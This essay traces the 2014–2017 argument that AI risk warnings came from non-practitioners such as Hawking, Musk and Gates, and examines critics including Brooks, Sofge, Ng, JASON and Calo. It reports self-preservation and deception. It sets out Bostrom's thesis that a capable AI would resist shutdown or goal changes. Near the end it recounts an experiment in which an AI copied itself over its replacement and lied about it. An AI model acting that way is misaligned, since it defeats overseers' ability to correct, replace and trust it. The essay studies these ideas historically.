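# The argument that AI risk warnings came from people who did not build AI

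## The warnings of 2014 and 2015 and who gave them

Between 2014 and 2017, many AI researchers and journalists argued that warnings about superintelligent AI deserved little weight because the best-known people giving them were philosophers, physicists and entrepreneurs who did not build AI systems. These critics said that the people who did build them were the ones in a position to know, and were not worried.

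The argument that AI risk warnings came from people who did not build AI can be called the non-practitioner argument. A practitioner is someone who does technical research on AI or builds AI systems, though people disagree about exactly where to draw the line. The argument is about whom to believe, so whether it is a good argument is a separate question from whether the risk is real. Judging it requires knowing something about what the warnings were and who gave them.

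### The terms, and what AI could do in 2014

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher who spent most of his career at Oxford. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills. A chess program does not meet this definition, and neither does the scientific community, which can do things no single person can but, as Bostrom points out, cannot hold a conversation in real time.

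Bostrom also supplied the second term, existential risk. *Existential Risks* (2002) defines it as a risk that threatens either to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail" what it could become. Extinction risk is narrower, covering only the chance that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. If people survived but lived under a tyranny forever, that would be an existential catastrophe but not an extinction. The public warnings of 2014 and 2015 mostly did not distinguish between the two.

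Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer writes. In machine learning, the programmer instead writes a procedure that adjusts a program, example by example, until its outputs fit the data. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, illustrates the difference with translation. Early systems relied on grammars that linguists coded by hand for each language. Later systems extracted statistical patterns from large collections of text in two languages, and their programmers did not need to speak either.

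Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Each layer is made of simple units that combine numbers from the previous layer and pass on the result. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections little by little until the last layer gives the right answer. The method became dominant in the early 2010s. According to Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, it had spread from Google to Microsoft, Baidu and Twitter by August 2014, and Google had bought the AI company DeepMind earlier that year.

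In 2014, AI was impressive at some tasks. Programs beat the best human players at chess, checkers, Scrabble and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, though at the board game Go they had only reached the level of a very strong amateur. Phones answered simple spoken questions, border gates in Europe and Australia recognised faces, and machine translation was rough but usable. Programs still struggled with common sense and ordinary language, and robots with natural environments. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, predicted that vision, speech understanding and translation would be "very good" within ten years (Design News, 2015), which suggests that a well-informed person did not yet consider them very good. Essentially every system in use was narrow, so a chess program could only play chess.

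### The newspaper article of May 2014

The first of the famous warnings appeared in Britain in May 2014, although a blog post, *We should take Skynet seriously*, had already quoted its text in April. *Stephen Hawking*, an article in The Independent about whether people were taking AI seriously enough, used the Hollywood film *Transcendence* as its starting point. It argued that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, but that "it might also be the last". According to the article, no known physical law would stop matter from computing better than a human brain does. It argued that the effects of AI would depend in the short term on who controlled it, and in the long term on whether anyone could control it at all. It complained that hardly anyone outside four non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the long-term problem of control.

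Despite the headline, Hawking was one of four authors. He was director of research at Cambridge's department of applied mathematics and theoretical physics. Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek were physics professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Wilczek had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the strong nuclear force. Stuart Russell, the only AI researcher by profession among the four, was a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard university textbook.

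Readers could easily miss Stuart Russell's part in the article. In its most quotable passage, aliens send word that they will arrive in a few decades, and humanity replies that it will leave the lights on. By December, Time was quoting this passage as Hawking's, without mentioning his three co-authors.

Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of one of the institutes mentioned in their article, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) noted this when it announced the article.

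### Bostrom's book

*Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September (Chen, 2014, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*). Its core claim is that a machine far more capable than people would be very good at achieving whatever goal its designers gave it, and they could easily give it a goal that leaves out something people care about. The machine would then have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off or rewriting the goal, since either would leave the goal unmet, and it might well be capable enough to succeed. The designers would therefore have to work out how to control the machine before they turned it on, because they might not get a second try.

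Bostrom's argument rests mainly on two theses, which Brundage (2015) explains in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book for the journal *Futures*. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. It is logically possible for a mind as able as Einstein's to want only to count the blades of grass in a yard. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different final goals tend to call for the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, keeping the final goal unchanged and acquiring resources. Together, the theses imply that a machine can be dangerous without malice. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make more paper clips, and which consumes everything within reach, including people, to do so.

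Sensible-sounding goals can go wrong too, so it is not enough to reply that nobody would build a machine with such a silly goal. Brundage quotes Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, who suggested that a machine told to keep people "safe and happy" might entomb them in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Bostrom likewise told Noema that it is quite hard to state what people want in English, let alone in computer code.

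The book also describes how a machine might get far ahead of people. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked under Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, set out the mechanism in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Computer scientists had also raised worries about such machines well before 2014. Brundage, who admired the book, thought it left open how fast an intelligence explosion would run, or whether a single project could outpace the rest of the world.

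Bostrom did not claim that any of this was about to happen. His first chapter reports surveys about human-level machine intelligence, meaning a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median expert gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Bostrom thought the chance that it would still not exist in 2075, or even in 2100, was higher than 10%. He also gave a higher probability than the experts did to superintelligence following soon after the human level. His 1998 paper had been bolder and made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

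Many early rebuttals depended on timing. Brundage complained that op-eds kept trying to debunk the warnings by listing the limits of current AI, which Bostrom had never disputed. Bostrom thought controlling AI was a hard enough problem to justify starting research decades ahead.

Bostrom was a professor in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute, another of the four institutes in the newspaper article. His contact with AI was academic. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a first degree that covered AI, philosophy, mathematics and logic, then a master's thesis in computational neuroscience and a doctorate in philosophy, but no post at an AI company or in a computer science department. He did have technical colleagues at the institute, where a visiting Financial Times writer found a dozen or so mathematicians, philosophers, computer scientists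 and engineers.

### Musk, Hawking and Gates

Elon Musk was recommending the book before it reached American shops. On 3 August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" and that people needed to be "super careful" with it. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduced this message and another from the same day, in which he hoped that humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

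His other famous remark came on 24 October 2014 at an MIT symposium on aeronautics and astronautics, when an audience member asked him about AI. "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon," he said, and he compared AI developers to the man in the stories who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will work. He also favoured some regulatory oversight. Newspapers widely repeated a phrase from the same answer, "our biggest existential threat", though Musk had put it rather tentatively. In the fuller quotation in Silicon Republic, he begins "If I had to guess" and says that the biggest threat is "probably" AI. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, reported this as a warning "in no uncertain terms".

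Musk ran the electric car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and was involved with AI partly as an investor. International Business Times' *Elon Musk* mentions his stake in Vicarious, a San Francisco start-up aiming for human-level vision, language and motor control. By the end of January 2015 he had also pledged $10 million for AI safety research. According to Brundage, $1.5 million of this would go toward a centre under Bostrom. Musk helped found the AI laboratory OpenAI in December 2015, after all of these remarks.

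Hawking spoke again at the start of December 2014, this time alone, to the BBC. The interviewer asked about improvements to the system he used to communicate, which Intel had developed. Hawking replied that primitive forms of AI had proved very useful, but that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He gave the same reason as Good, that such a machine would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate and humans, held back by slow biological evolution, could not compete. Hawking was a physicist, but he perhaps depended on AI more directly than the other speakers here, as a user. He had motor neurone disease, and *Is Stephen Hawking right?* in The Conversation explains that his system predicted his next word from his past choices, much as a phone does.

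Gates gave his warning on 28 January 2015, during a question-and-answer session on Reddit. A user asked him how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. He replied, "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." He expected machines to take over many jobs first, which would be good if people managed it well, and to become intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades later. He said he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. Gates had made his career in software, though not as an AI researcher, and by then he was best known as a philanthropist. He still followed AI products closely enough to describe, in the same session, a Microsoft project called Personal Agent that would remember things for its users and help them decide what to pay attention to.

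The press soon grouped these three men together. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary* appeared the day after the Reddit session. Two years later, Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, a sceptical column by Michael Shermer, opened with Musk's tweet, Hawking's line to the BBC and Gates's reply, but did not mention Russell.

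On the day of Gates's answer, VentureBeat contrasted it with the view of Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's managing director of research, who had called AI doomsday scenarios closer to science fiction than to fact. VentureBeat concluded that "those in charge of the products aren't as concerned".

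## The argument as it was made from 2014 to 2017

VentureBeat's comment on Gates is a short version of an argument that many others made over the next three years. Written out in full, the non-practitioner argument has three premises:

1. The warnings came from people who were not practitioners (the outsider premise).
2. Practitioners themselves were not worried (the consensus premise).
3. Practitioners are the people best placed to judge the risk (the authority premise).

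The conclusion is that the warnings deserve little weight.

The argument depends mainly on the consensus and authority premises. If the best judges of a risk think it is small, that counts against a warning no matter who gave it. The outsider premise matters because it supports the other two. A leading AI researcher who gave the same warning would be an exception to the outsider premise, and would also make it harder to say that practitioners were not worried. The outsider premise proves little on its own, because showing that a physicist is not the best judge of AI does not show what the best judges think.

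Nobody at the time set the argument out in numbered steps. Most people who used it stated only one or two of its premises and left readers to supply the rest. They also drew quite different conclusions from it.

### Rodney Brooks and Popular Science

Rodney Brooks, a pioneer of robotics, made this argument early. He had co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and then Rethink Robotics, which made a factory robot called Baxter. In November 2014, less than three weeks after Musk's remark about summoning the demon, Brooks wrote a blog post that Robohub soon published online as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He began by complaining about "high profile people who are in tech but not AI" and their speculation about malevolent machines.

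This is the outsider premise, but the rest of Brooks's post is about the technology. He argued that deep learning could teach a program to tell pictures of cats from other pictures, but did not give it any idea of what a cat is or any goals of its own. A Roomba does not know that people exist and treats them like any other obstacle. Faster computers alone would not close the gap. People had flown winged aircraft for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch like a bird, and they did it mainly by working out the equations. Brooks thought it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years", and called such worry "pure fear mongering".

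One piece of Brooks's evidence counts against the authority premise. He cited a report by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague, and Kaj Sotala on 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala found no difference between experts' and non-experts' predictions. Brooks took this to mean that "no one knows, they just guess". If so, his own estimate of several centuries was also a guess, and his career in robotics did not make it a better guess than Musk's.

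The journalist Erik Sofge made the argument more completely in Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), published within days of Gates's Reddit session. He had already questioned several AI researchers for a print article, and decided to release their answers early. He explained that he had chosen them for their research history and their experience with machine learning and deep learning, the methods people usually had in mind when they talked about machines matching human intelligence, and not for their published opinions. "If anyone knows whether it's time to panic, it's these researchers," he wrote, stating the authority premise directly.

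Sofge's sources were Dileep George, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. LeCun ran AI research at Facebook, Bengio headed the machine learning laboratory at the University of Montreal, and both were pioneers of deep learning. George had co-founded Vicarious, a start-up in which Musk held a stake. Musk had said he invested to keep an eye on AI, so Sofge asked the other co-founder, D. Scott Phoenix, what Vicarious was doing to guard against superintelligence, and reported that it was doing nothing.

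Sofge concluded from these answers that "genuine A.I. researchers", by which he meant people who struggle to make systems work at all, were not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them. Four people from two companies and two universities are weak evidence about a whole field. Their answers also seem to have been more guarded than his headline. LeCun thought Musk exaggerated when he compared AI with nuclear weapons, but also that people had misinterpreted the comparison. By Sofge's account, Bengio did not rule out future danger. Sofge allowed that some researchers were "pondering the question", and his last paragraph describes superintelligence as a low priority for them, which is weaker than saying they saw no danger. He ended by asking why anyone should let "random, unsupported comments", even from Bill Gates, persuade them otherwise.

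The print article followed in the March issue. In its online version, Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, Sofge wrote that even Musk and Hawking did not necessarily have "a solid understanding" of AI research, and so fell back on assumptions from science fiction. Of those who did work in AI, he wrote, "few are particularly worried about runaway superintelligence". George said the field was a long way from building anything that should concern the public, and LeCun said human-level AI was a very difficult goal. Bengio said the fear-mongering was what worried people in his field.

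In March, Sofge relied on the same group of researchers but drew a stronger conclusion, stating that an imminent robot uprising "is not a threat". The headline left out "imminent". In January he had only asked why people were listening to Gates.

### Andrew Ng and Ramez Naam

At the end of February 2015, the website Fusion published a profile of Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford, built AI systems at Google and become chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. The full headline of the profile, now on Splinter as *The case against killer robots*, attributed the case to "a guy actually working on artificial intelligence". The profile described Musk and Hawking as "not intimately familiar with today's technologies".

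Those words are the interviewer's. Ng spoke as a practitioner, saying that "for those of us shipping AI technology" there was no realistic path from current software to software that turns evil, but he did not say in the interview that anyone should ignore Musk or Hawking because of their professions. He also reported that most of the people he talked to did not think the field was on the way to sentient machines. This is a modest version of the consensus premise, because it covers only people Ng talked to. The interviewer wrote that not all practitioners were so relaxed, and gave the example of Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, who had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google.

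In May 2015, Ramez Naam published *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* on Marginal Revolution. Naam had worked at Microsoft, where he briefed Gates on progress in search. He began the post, which is mostly quotations, by saying that Musk, Hawking and Gates had not, as far as he knew, done AI research or worked substantially with AI. He then asked what "actual AI researchers" thought and quoted four of them.

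Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued that the popular fear confuses intelligence with autonomy, since making a computer smarter does not give it a will of its own. Michael Littman of Brown University took some near-term dangers seriously, such as trading programs that crash the economy, but found predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" unrealistic. Ng's quotation came from the Fusion profile and LeCun's from his interview with Sofge. LeCun was answering people who asked what would stop a benevolent superintelligence from removing its own safeguards. He said most of them were not AI researchers "or even computer scientists". So at least one leading practitioner used the outsider premise, though about people who asked that question.

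Naam did not say what readers should conclude. He also acknowledged that he was not an AI researcher, though he had managed some. A few days later, Brown's computer science department shared the piece with a less careful summary. Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*, described it as saying that Musk, Hawking and Gates were worried despite "a lack of AI expertise".

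The blogger Scott Alexander published the first prominent reply, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, on Slate Star Codex the same month. He treated Sofge's January piece, the profile of Ng, and Naam's post as one argument, and described how he thought it had arisen. Around 2007, he recalled, people told him to come back when someone other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in the risk. Once Gates, Hawking, and Musk said they did, he wrote, people objected instead that real experts did not. Alexander complained that all three pieces relied on the same few "cherry-picked" researchers, and listed prominent researchers who had taken the risk seriously.

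He was right that the pool was small. Sofge's two articles, the profile and Naam's post rely on seven unworried practitioners in total, and two of the four people Naam quoted had already appeared in the earlier pieces. But the consensus premise could still be true. Sofge said he had picked his researchers without regard to their published opinions, so they might have been typical. Etzioni tried to supply better evidence with a survey article in 2016, and Dafoe and Russell (2016) replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

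### The JASON report

In January 2017 a version of the consensus premise reached the US Department of Defense in a report on AI that the department had requested from JASON, an independent panel of scientists that advises the US government. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) publicised the report on 11 January.

JASON distinguished AI, which it described as oriented around specific tasks, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), the attempt to build machines that can do any task a human might do. In the report's best-known sentence, as quoted in The Verge's *Scientists advising the US military say fears of an AI existential threat*, JASON wrote that to most people in computer science, "the claimed 'existential threats' posed by AI seem at best uninformed". The panel added that these fears did not fit the directions in which AI research was advancing fastest, and that they came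 from AGI, in "dire predictions about one small area of research".

JASON was therefore using part of the non-practitioner argument. The sentence states the consensus premise outright and would have little point unless computer scientists were good judges of the matter. The outsider premise is only implied. Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* reported that the panel gave Musk's phrase about the "biggest existential threat" as an example of public suspicion that was not always based on fact. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* also said that AGI was visible out of proportion to its size or success "among futurists, science fiction writers, and the public". But JASON's stated reason for thinking the warnings wrong was its view that the research was not heading toward AGI, rather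 than who had given them.

It is not clear how JASON knew what most computer scientists thought. The panel said its briefings came mostly from academics, so it may just have been repeating what they told it.

The panel advised the department to keep its investment in AGI "modest" and spend more on AI that assists people. It also did not think existing AI was safe to rely on. The Federation of American Scientists quoted its warning that deep neural networks are "almost unknowably intricate" and fail in ways that engineers have little intuition for. Motherboard's headline, that AI "won't threaten humanity", went well beyond the panel's sentence, which described how some claims seem to computer scientists.

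### Brooks in July 2017

Until July 2017, most people had used the argument against predictions. That month, Brooks used it against a policy proposal. Musk had told a meeting of US governors that AI was the biggest risk "we face as a civilization" and that governments should regulate it before it was too late. Brooks responded two days later at a robotics event at MIT. According to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*, he said that the people who gave such warnings had one thing in common: "they don't work in artificial intelligence themselves". He added that he and others in the field knew "how hard it is to get anything to work at product level".

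The outsider premise, an opening aside in 2014, became Brooks's main point. He also gave a reason to believe the authority premise, arguing that people who build products learn how hard it is to make a machine do anything reliably, and that people who have not built one underestimate this. Brooks was at least making a claim about what practitioners know that others do not, which Sofge had mostly taken for granted.

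The premise that Musk was an outsider had become harder to defend after he co-founded OpenAI. The phrase "work in artificial intelligence" is vague enough to cover both founding a laboratory and doing its research, though Brooks might have replied that the two are not the same.

Two other speakers at the event sided with Brooks. Gil Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, objected to stoking fears of a dystopian future. Tye Brady, the chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, said, "We will always be in charge of our technology." Journalists were still using Sofge's format. Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* presented responses to Musk's comments from people who worked on AI, including Etzioni, who called Musk's concern "a distraction" from AI's effects on jobs and weapons.

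### Calo's essay and its two versions

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, brought the argument into academic writing on policy with an essay for policymakers, investors and students. He revised the essay's key sentence between the draft and the printed version.

In a draft of *Artificial Intelligence Policy* dated 8 August, Calo (2017) wrote that nothing in the technical literature suggested a way to fully model even a lower mammal's intelligence. He said this "explains why" claims of an AI apocalypse came almost exclusively from people such as Musk, Hawking and Bostrom, who had "no formal training in the field". Nine days later, an Irish Times blog post, *Sorry Elon Musk, the machines will not win*, quoted from the draft.

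In the version the UC Davis Law Review printed later that year, the sentence begins "Some say this explains why", and the same three men instead "lack work experience in the field". A footnote cites Brooks's July remark.

With "Some say", Calo was reporting the outsider premise instead of asserting it. The change from training to work experience removed a claim that was wrong, or at least very hard to defend, because Bostrom's first degree had covered AI. Calo did not explain the revision, so it is unclear whether this was his reason. In the printed essay he also writes, "I am a law professor with no formal training in AI". If a lack of formal training were enough to discount someone's views on AI, it would count against Calo as well. He could answer that he had asked people in the field, but Bostrom also had technical colleagues to ask.

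Calo's sentence also reverses the usual argument. Sofge and Brooks inferred that the warnings were unreliable from who was giving them. Calo began with a technical claim, that there is no known path to superintelligence, and used it to explain why mostly outsiders were worried, since people who know the field can see that the path is missing. On this version, the professions of the people giving the warnings result from the weakness of the case, and the argument depends on the technical claim being right.

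Calo acknowledged exceptions. In another footnote he credited Stuart Russell with comparing AI to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, and described Russell as one of a "handful of AI experts to join Musk and others" in voicing concern publicly. A handful is consistent with "almost exclusively", but "join" is misleading about the order, at least for the public warnings, since Russell's newspaper article with Hawking came out three months before Musk's message about nuclear weapons. A page after the sentence about outsiders, Calo also wrote that he had attended several events where "established computer scientists" had put forward some version of the doomsday scenario, though he thought theirs was probably not the mainstream view.

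### Overpopulation on Mars

People also made a different argument in these years that is easy to confuse with this one. Ng gave its most famous version in the Fusion profile, where he said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In hundreds of years, people might have colonised Mars and overpopulation there might be a serious problem, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He kept using the comparison. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that he made it at a conference in San Francisco, and the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) quoted it again.

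According to the remark, dangerous AI is very far off, perhaps hundreds or thousands of years, and nobody can do useful work on the problem this early. Neither claim depends on who gave the warnings. If Hawking had spent his career on neural networks, the non-practitioner argument would not apply to him, but the comparison with Mars would be just as good or bad.

People can also check the claim about distance directly by looking at what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. Ng offered some evidence of this kind when he pointed out that translation programs had processed far more text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people. He concluded that human learning must work very differently. Anyone can weigh that reasoning without knowing Ng's profession.

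In practice, the argument about professions and the argument that superintelligence was far off supported each other. Most newspaper readers could not judge how far off superintelligence was, so they had to take somebody's word for it, and Ng's job was the reason to take his. The argument about professions also relied on the one about distance. Brooks's 2014 post mentions that the worriers did not work in AI, but nearly all of it is about how far off superintelligence was. A reader who later decided that Brooks was wrong to say it was centuries away would find little else in the post except the remark about professions.

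### Three different conclusions

People used the non-practitioner argument to support three conclusions of increasing strength. The weakest was that the word of Musk, Hawking or Gates deserved little weight. A stronger one was that the risk was low, and the strongest was that policymakers could ignore the risk.

| Text | Premises used | Conclusion drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks in Robohub, 2014 | Outsider | The risk is low for centuries, and worrying is a waste of time |
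| Sofge in Popular Science, January 2015 | All three | Gates's and Musk's word deserves little weight |
| Sofge in Popular Science, March 2015 | All three | The risk is low |
| Profile of Ng in Splinter, 2015 | Outsider and authority; consensus with exceptions | The danger is too distant to work on |
| Naam in Marginal Revolution, 2015 | Outsider; consensus by quotation | None stated |
| JASON, 2017 | Consensus; outsider by implication | The fears are uninformed; spend modestly on AGI |
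| Brooks in Axios, July 2017 | Outsider and authority | Musk's call for regulation is misplaced |
| Calo, 2017 | Outsider, as other people's view; consensus with exceptions | The risk is low; policymakers should give it limited attention |

Accepting the weakest conclusion does not require accepting the others. Discounting a person's opinion leaves the listener where they were before hearing it, and is not evidence that the opposite is true. The argument can move from "Musk's opinion counts for little" to "the risk is low" only if practitioners have examined the risk and judged it to be small. If they had not thought about it much, their lack of worry would show very little. Sofge's phrase "low-priority research topic" fits either possibility.

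A low risk does not by itself justify having no policy, because governments prepare for unlikely disasters when the damage would be great enough. Calo acknowledged this, writing that if there was even a remote chance of catastrophe, "perhaps we should pay some attention to the issue". He argued for limiting that attention because work on superintelligence would take policymakers' time away from biased algorithms, privacy and lost jobs, an argument that does not depend on anyone's profession either.

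None of these authors quite said that governments should ignore the risk. Brooks and his fellow speakers came closest, in response to Musk's call for regulation. Other people advising on policy in the same years took the risk seriously. In *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to control advanced AI, welcomed an October 2016 White House report that recommended investing in research on AI's "longer-term capabilities" and how to manage their challenges. In August 2017, the same month as Calo's draft, The Washington Times (2017) covered a study for Harvard's Belfer Center that called it speculative but plausible that superintelligence posed "a potentially existential threat to humanity".

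## Why the argument persuaded people who built AI

The argument was flattering to people who built AI because it made them the experts. That may explain some of its appeal, but they also had evidence that newspaper readers did not. An engineer who has watched a hundred systems fail has a reason to doubt that the next one will take over the world. Other influences, such as being tired of hearing about Hawking, would have led engineers to dismiss the warnings whether or not they were true.

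### Machines that kept failing

In January 2016, MIT Technology Review published *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight, 2016), an interview with Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer whom Sofge had quoted a year earlier. The introduction made a version of the non-practitioner argument, saying that the direst warnings sounded overblown to many of the people "actually developing the technology". Knight asked whether Bengio had ever expected to have to explain that AI was not about to take over the world. Bengio replied that researchers fight to make their machines slightly more intelligent, "but they are still so stupid". He said he used to think the field should be called "artificial stupidity".

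The public mostly saw systems that worked, while Bengio saw the years of small progress behind them, along with mundane factors such as more data and faster computers. He said the results looked magical only "to the naked eye". He complained that journalists liked the story of someone in a garage having one amazing idea, and that companies liked to tell a similar story about themselves.

Knight also asked about machines that improve themselves, which Good's intelligence explosion requires. Bengio said that nobody built AI that way "these days". He said a machine learning system acquires information from "millions of examples" and improves "very, very slowly, and in very specialized ways". A machine that redesigns itself at an ever-increasing rate must have seemed like a different technology to researchers who spent weeks getting a network to label pictures slightly better.

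Bengio's description of how a network learns from data is a good reason to doubt that the methods of 2016 were about to produce an intelligence explosion. It is a weaker reason to reject Good's argument, which was about a machine that could already design machines. Someone could accept Bengio's description and still think that a later machine might be able to do AI research.

Bengio seems to have known that he was talking about the present. Ford (2018) asked him about the same scenario in *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with 23 people, most of them AI researchers. Bengio called it "science fiction as far as I'm concerned", but added that things might be different in a few decades and that he had no idea.

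Failures in the laboratory were also a poor guide to how fast AI would improve. Bengio told Ford that his own group's image-captioning results amazed him in 2014, and that a year earlier he would have said the group could not do it within a year.

### Performance and competence

Rodney Brooks had a theory about why outsiders overestimated AI. He set it out in 2015, when the website Edge asked writers and scientists about machines that think. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) distinguishes performance, which is doing a particular task well, from competence, the broader understanding that a person who does the task well would normally have. In a 2017 essay that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Brooks wrote that we watch someone do one task and "guess at competence over a much bigger set of tasks". This habit works well for judging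 people, but he thought it misled us about machines.

In one of his examples, a deep learning program captions a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person would give the same caption, but could also point to the baby, would know roughly how a baby's body fits together, and could work out where to hold a bottle to feed it. It is natural to assume that the program can do these things too.

According to Brooks, the program could do none of these things. It might have learned that an eye-like patch and a foot-like patch tend to go with the label "baby", but it had no way to work out where the eyes should be in relation to the feet. It could label a collage of disconnected baby parts a baby, whereas a person would immediately see that the image was grotesque. An observer could therefore infer very little from a correct caption about what else the program could do.

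This appealed to practitioners because it explained how Hawking could be brilliant and still wrong about AI. It also gave them a specific advantage over him, since they knew what was inside the program and had seen what it did with the next picture. It is a better defence of the authority premise than anything in Sofge's articles, though it is harder to say whether building AI gives someone real authority about its long-run risk. Bengio similarly told Knight that people had seen demonstrations of programs that could describe images or say things in English, and had connected them with the science fiction they knew.

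I. J. Good and Bostrom, however, did not reason this way. Bostrom's argument was about a future machine that would have broad competence by definition, so he was not inferring anything from image captions. Brooks's diagnosis probably fits a reader alarmed by a news story about a clever program much better than it fits *Superintelligence*.

Brooks's essay also contains evidence against trusting practitioners too much. He wrote that image labelling in 2014 worked much better than AI practitioners would have predicted five years earlier. He also recalled that backpropagation, the procedure for training neural networks, succeeded in deep learning thirty years after its invention, and that many researchers had been sure in that time that it had no future. Brooks wrote that they were wrong, but that it would not have been surprising if they had been right. As in his 2014 post, he admitted that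 nobody knew how long the next steps would take, yet he concluded that fears of runaway AI were "not even remotely well grounded".

### Nothing to test

Machine learning researchers usually settle disagreements by running experiments. To find out which of two methods is better, for example, they can train both on the same data and compare the scores. Researchers who doubted the warnings of 2014 could not check them this way. The newspaper article by Hawking, Russell and their co-authors appealed to the laws of physics, and Bostrom's two theses were about intelligence and goals in general. Neither the article nor the theses came with code or a result about an existing system.

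In his 2014 post on Robohub, Brooks wrote that the science was settled on subjects such as evolution and climate change but had hardly started on AI. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017), a summary of his later essay, said more bluntly that anyone who predicted a leap from specialised programs to general AI and could not explain where it would come from was "just making stuff up".

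Bengio described the same habit of mind after he had changed his own view, in his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote that AI researchers are used to running many experiments before they draw conclusions. He thought this question required them to reason more as social scientists do, by projecting beyond the situations they had data about. In *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, he told the podcast Obsolete that this made some colleagues uneasy because he could not offer a simulation of AI's future comparable to a climate model.

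It is reasonable to give less weight to a claim that nobody can check than to one backed by measurements. That is a reason to be unsure, but some practitioners were certain. In the Fortune article *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, Sherman (2015) quoted Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the machine intelligence company Numenta, on the coming decades: "There won't be an intelligence explosion. There is no existential threat." Hawkins had no experiment to show this either, so the lack of tests was as much a reason to doubt his prediction as Bostrom's.

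Researchers later found ways to test parts of the argument. In his 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said that the concerns had once been "a little bit theoretical" and that experiments had since borne them out. In one of his examples, an AI system found in its files that a newer version was going to replace it. It copied itself over the new version and gave a false answer when asked what had happened. The experiment was controlled, and the system did not escape. Sceptical researchers could still dispute what the result meant, but no such result existed in 2014.

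### Famous names and film robots

Practitioners often encountered the warnings when interviewers asked them to comment on a famous person's remark. Knight asked Bengio whether researchers might accidentally "unleash the demon", slightly misquoting Musk. Bengio had worked on neural networks since the 1980s, and he was being asked to respond to a metaphor from the head of a car company. When Ford raised the subject with Bengio two years later, he too began with Musk and Hawking.

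The philosopher Daniel Dennett noticed that famous names were giving the warnings credibility. In *The Singularity*, written for the same Edge collection as Brooks's essay, Dennett (2015) compared the idea of machines taking over to an urban legend. He asked sarcastically how anyone could not take it seriously once it had "illustrious converts" such as Musk and Hawking. Dennett did not build AI either, but many people who did must have shared his irritation.

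Writers also kept linking the warnings to film robots. Sherman compared the public mood to the B movies of the 1950s and mentioned *Chappie*, a robot film due out the next day. Castellanos (2017), in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away From Matching*, reported LeCun's view that superhuman AI was a long way off and described robots turning on humanity as a "Hollywood-like idea". Brooks, in his Robohub post, presented the new warnings as the same old fear and listed films going back to *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which a computer decides it cannot trust people and starts killing them.

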